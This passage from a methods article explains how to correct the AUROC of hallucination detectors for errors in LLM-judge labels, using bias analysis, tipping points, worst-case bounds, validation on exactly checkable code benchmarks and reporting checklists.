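1. Choose a distribution for each error rate. If an audit found that the judge caught 72 of 80 hallucinated answers and passed 102 of 120 correct ones, Beta(73, 9) and Beta(103, 19) are suitable choices. A beta distribution covers values from 0 to 1, and its two parameters here are the counts of right and wrong labels, plus one each.
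2. Draw a sensitivity and a specificity, and calculate the corrected AUROC.
3. Vary the measured AUROC as well, to allow for the limited number of test answers.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. Report the median, the range that contains the middle 95% of the possible results, and the share of draws that were impossible.

With these distributions, the corrected AUROC would range from about 0.77 to 0.87 without step 3 and from about 0.75 to 0.88 with it. A researcher who hasn't audited the labels has to take error rates from other studies and should use wider distributions, because a judge's error rates can vary from one model's answers to another's.

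Impossible draws become common when hallucinations are rare. At a 10% hallucination rate, the same judge flags 22.5% of the answers and the detector's measured AUROC is 0.616. About a fifth of the draws from the same two distributions would give an AUROC above 1 or a negative hallucination rate. Discarding them removes nearly every draw with a specificity below 0.82, but the remaining corrected AUROCs still range from about 0.69 to almost 1. Reporting only their median would hide this uncertainty.

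### Tipping points for comparing detectors

Both versions assume that label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. When two detectors perform similarly, it is more useful to drop that assumption and calculate how strongly the errors would have to favour the leader to explain its lead. Statisticians call this value a tipping point.

In the earlier example, detector B's observed AUROC of 0.764 was 0.024 higher than detector A's 0.740. The label source had a PPV of 0.80 and missed no hallucinations, so one fifth of the comparisons behind each AUROC were between an answer it wrongly flagged and one it passed. If B scores the wrongly flagged answer higher in 12 percentage points more of these comparisons than A does, that alone accounts for the whole lead (0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024).

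The tipping point is the observed lead divided by (1 − PPV):

| PPV of the labels | Lead of 0.024 | Lead of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 points | 25 points |
| 0.80 | 12 points | 50 points |
| 0.90 | 24 points | 100 points |
| 0.95 | 48 points | Impossible |

A gap of 12 points is plausible. In the earlier length example, the figure for the length detector was 81%, which is 31 points above the 50% expected from random errors. A lead of 0.10 is much safer with the same labels, because erasing it would take a gap of 50 points, which would be very unusual.

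The true AUROCs can be equal at a gap smaller than the tipping point. A detector that gives high scores to wrongly flagged answers also tends to rank them above real hallucinations, which lowers its true AUROC. If this second effect is as large as the first, as it was for A and B, a gap of about 7 points makes the true AUROCs equal. The gap between A and B was 20 points, and A was the better detector.

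When the judge also misses hallucinations, there is a second tipping point for the hallucinated answers. With the judge from the worked example, a lead of 0.024 disappears if the leader scores answers the judge wrongly flagged above those the judge correctly passed 13 percentage points more often. The lead also disappears if the leader scores caught hallucinations above missed ones 41 percentage points more often. The false alarms deserve more attention because they affect more of the pairs.

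An audit can check whether such a gap exists, but an ordinary random sample contains few of the wrongly flagged answers needed to estimate it. In the comparison between A and B, a random audit of 200 answers would include only about 20. If the two detectors' scores are unrelated among correct answers, the estimated gap would have a margin of error of about 20 points. It is better to sample from the 500 flagged answers. Checking 250 of them would find about 50 wrongly flagged ones and reduce the margin to about 12 points, or less if the detectors are similar. Because this label source misses no hallucinations, checking all 500 would correct every label error in the test set.

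### Worst-case bounds

If researchers know from an audit how many labels are wrong but not which ones, they can still calculate the lowest and highest possible true AUROC without assuming anything about how the errors relate to the detector's scores.

The true AUROC is highest if the correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged are the lowest-scoring flagged answers, and the hallucinations it missed are the highest-scoring passed answers. It is lowest if the wrongly flagged answers are instead the highest-scoring in their group and the missed hallucinations the lowest-scoring in theirs. For each case, the researcher changes the labels of those answers and recalculates the AUROC.

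In the worked example, 90 of the 450 flags and 40 of the 550 passes are wrong. Given only these counts and the measured AUROC of 0.718, we can't rule out any true AUROC from 0.47 to 0.98. The detector's actual scores narrow this range only slightly. If the scores in each true class follow bell curves of equal width, the range is about 0.48 to 0.91, so the detector could be excellent or no better than chance.

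The bounds are wide because each answer belongs to hundreds of pairs, and in the worst case every mistake falls where it affects the most pairs. With only ten wrong flags among the 1,000 labels, the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.699 to 0.739. Real judges are unlikely to make mistakes in exactly this pattern, so the bounds give the possible range of the true AUROC, not the likely range.

Comparing two detectors requires a joint calculation because both are evaluated against the same wrong labels. Subtracting one detector's lowest possible AUROC from the other's highest would assume a different set of label errors for each. The researcher should instead rank the answers by each detector's scores and change the labels of those whose two ranks differ most. If the leading detector stays ahead in this worst case, no set of that many label errors can explain its lead.

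### Trying a correction where the answers can be checked

Researchers can test a correction for label errors on tasks where software checks the answers exactly. They hide the exact labels, have a judge label every answer, and then reveal the exact labels for a random audit of perhaps 200 answers. They use the audit to correct the detector's AUROC and compare the result with the AUROC computed from all the exact labels. Repeating this with many random audits shows whether the 95% intervals contain that exact-label AUROC about 95% of the time.

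Ielanskyi and colleagues used two suitable datasets. In BigCodeBench, the model writes Python code, and short programs called unit tests check whether the code behaves as required. COLLIE is the constrained-writing task mentioned earlier. In both, the detector scores answers that the model wrote itself, as it would in ordinary question answering.

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) provides a third option, a benchmark of 1,951 pairs of code completions in seven programming languages. One completion in each pair comes from a real project, and the other is a copy with one change that introduces a hallucination, such as an invented function or a package that doesn't exist. The researchers ran both versions and kept a pair only if the original worked and the altered one produced the expected error. Three experts then reviewed the pairs.

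The benchmark's results for eight LLM judges give their exact error rates. Since half the completions are hallucinated, the shrinkage formula predicts what a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score with each judge's labels. Four of the judges are shown here:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.716 | 0.791 | 0.653 |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.836 | 0.941 | 0.736 |
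| GPT-5.4 | 0.865 | 0.962 | 0.750 |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 0.938 | 0.982 | 0.777 |

If a real detector's measured AUROC differed from the prediction by more than chance allows, the judge's errors would have to depend on the detector's scores. That could easily happen here, because GPT-5.4 labelled both completions correctly in 94.6% of pairs with an undefined variable but in only 67.9% of those with a false import. A detector that also performs poorly on imports would make many of the same mistakes as GPT-5.4. Erfanian and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy but did not test a correction for their errors.

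These error rates should not be reused for ordinary code. The benchmark kept only pairs that had misled some of a panel of four judges, so it is harder than a random sample. Also, Claude wrote the altered completions, so a detector that relies on a model's uncertainty about its own answers would be scoring text that the model didn't write.

Exact checks can also be incomplete, since a program may pass every unit test and still fail on an untested input. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs pass and 30 of those are wrong. The test labels then have an NPV of 0.90, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.77 if the errors were random. Erfanian and colleagues left out logic errors and outdated functions because running the code would not reliably expose them, so a completion that runs without an error may still be wrong.

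The detector rankings of Ielanskyi and colleagues show why success on code would not establish success on question answering. They combined their results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, by treating each comparison of two detectors on the same dataset and model as a game. No detector was best everywhere. EigenScore and G-NLL, which adds up the negative log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, did well on the longer answers in code generation, and simple methods were often competitive outside question answering. Most judges also failed to reproduce the exact ranking on COLLIE.

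A different ranking on code does not prove that the question-answering labels were wrong, because some detectors may work better on one task than the other. The failure rates also differ, with 65% to 93% of the models' answers failing on BigCodeBench, compared with the 4% to 46% noted earlier for question answering. Judges also make different mistakes on the two tasks. A judge may accept a false import because it doesn't know the package, but reject a correct trivia answer because it includes a date missing from the reference. If a correction fails on tasks with exact checks, researchers should not trust it elsewhere without further evidence. Even if it succeeds, they still need to audit it on the answers where they want to use it.

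### What to report

Readers can repeat these calculations only if a paper gives the necessary numbers. Medicine's standard list, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. They include the reference standard in enough detail to repeat it, the reason for choosing it, any cutoffs, and whether the people applying it could see the results of the test being evaluated. They also include a table comparing the two tests' results and the precision of every estimate.

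A checklist alone does not guarantee good reporting. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies included only 1.4 more items on average after the first version of the checklist appeared in 2003.

*Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an extension for studies without a perfect reference. Researchers following it should define the target condition, state the model's assumptions, and justify the priors used in the main and sensitivity analyses. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which 28% of latent class studies gave no evidence of checking the model's assumptions or fit. Xie and colleagues propose that researchers also report how they handled an imperfect reference and discuss possible bias in the prevalence estimate.

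The following list adapts these requirements to hallucination detectors, with example entries based mainly on the worked example:

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The target, including rules for refusals and partly correct answers | An answer is hallucinated if any claim is false. Refusals are left out and counted separately. |
| The label source, with the model version, full prompt, settings and any cutoff | One LLM judge at temperature 0, with the prompt in the appendix. We chose both before seeing any detector scores. |
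| The label source's error rates, with counts and intervals | Sensitivity 72/80 = 0.90 (0.81 to 0.95); specificity 102/120 = 0.85 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| The hallucination rate, both as labelled and as estimated | The judge flagged 45%; the audit found 40% (33% to 47%). |
| How the audit chose and labelled answers | 200 answers chosen at random from the test set. Two people labelled each one without seeing the judge's label or the detector's score, and a third settled disagreements. |
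| Any overlap between the judge and the detector | Different model families and no shared training labels. Wrongly flagged answers outscored correctly passed ones 54% of the time (39% to 69%). |
| Raw and corrected results for every detector | AUROC 0.718 with the judge's labels, 0.80 after correction (0.75 to 0.88), and 0.82 with the 200 human labels alone |
| The bias analysis, including impossible draws and tipping points | All draws were possible. The lead of 0.024 over the next detector disappears if its wrongly flagged answers outscore correctly passed ones 13 points more often. |
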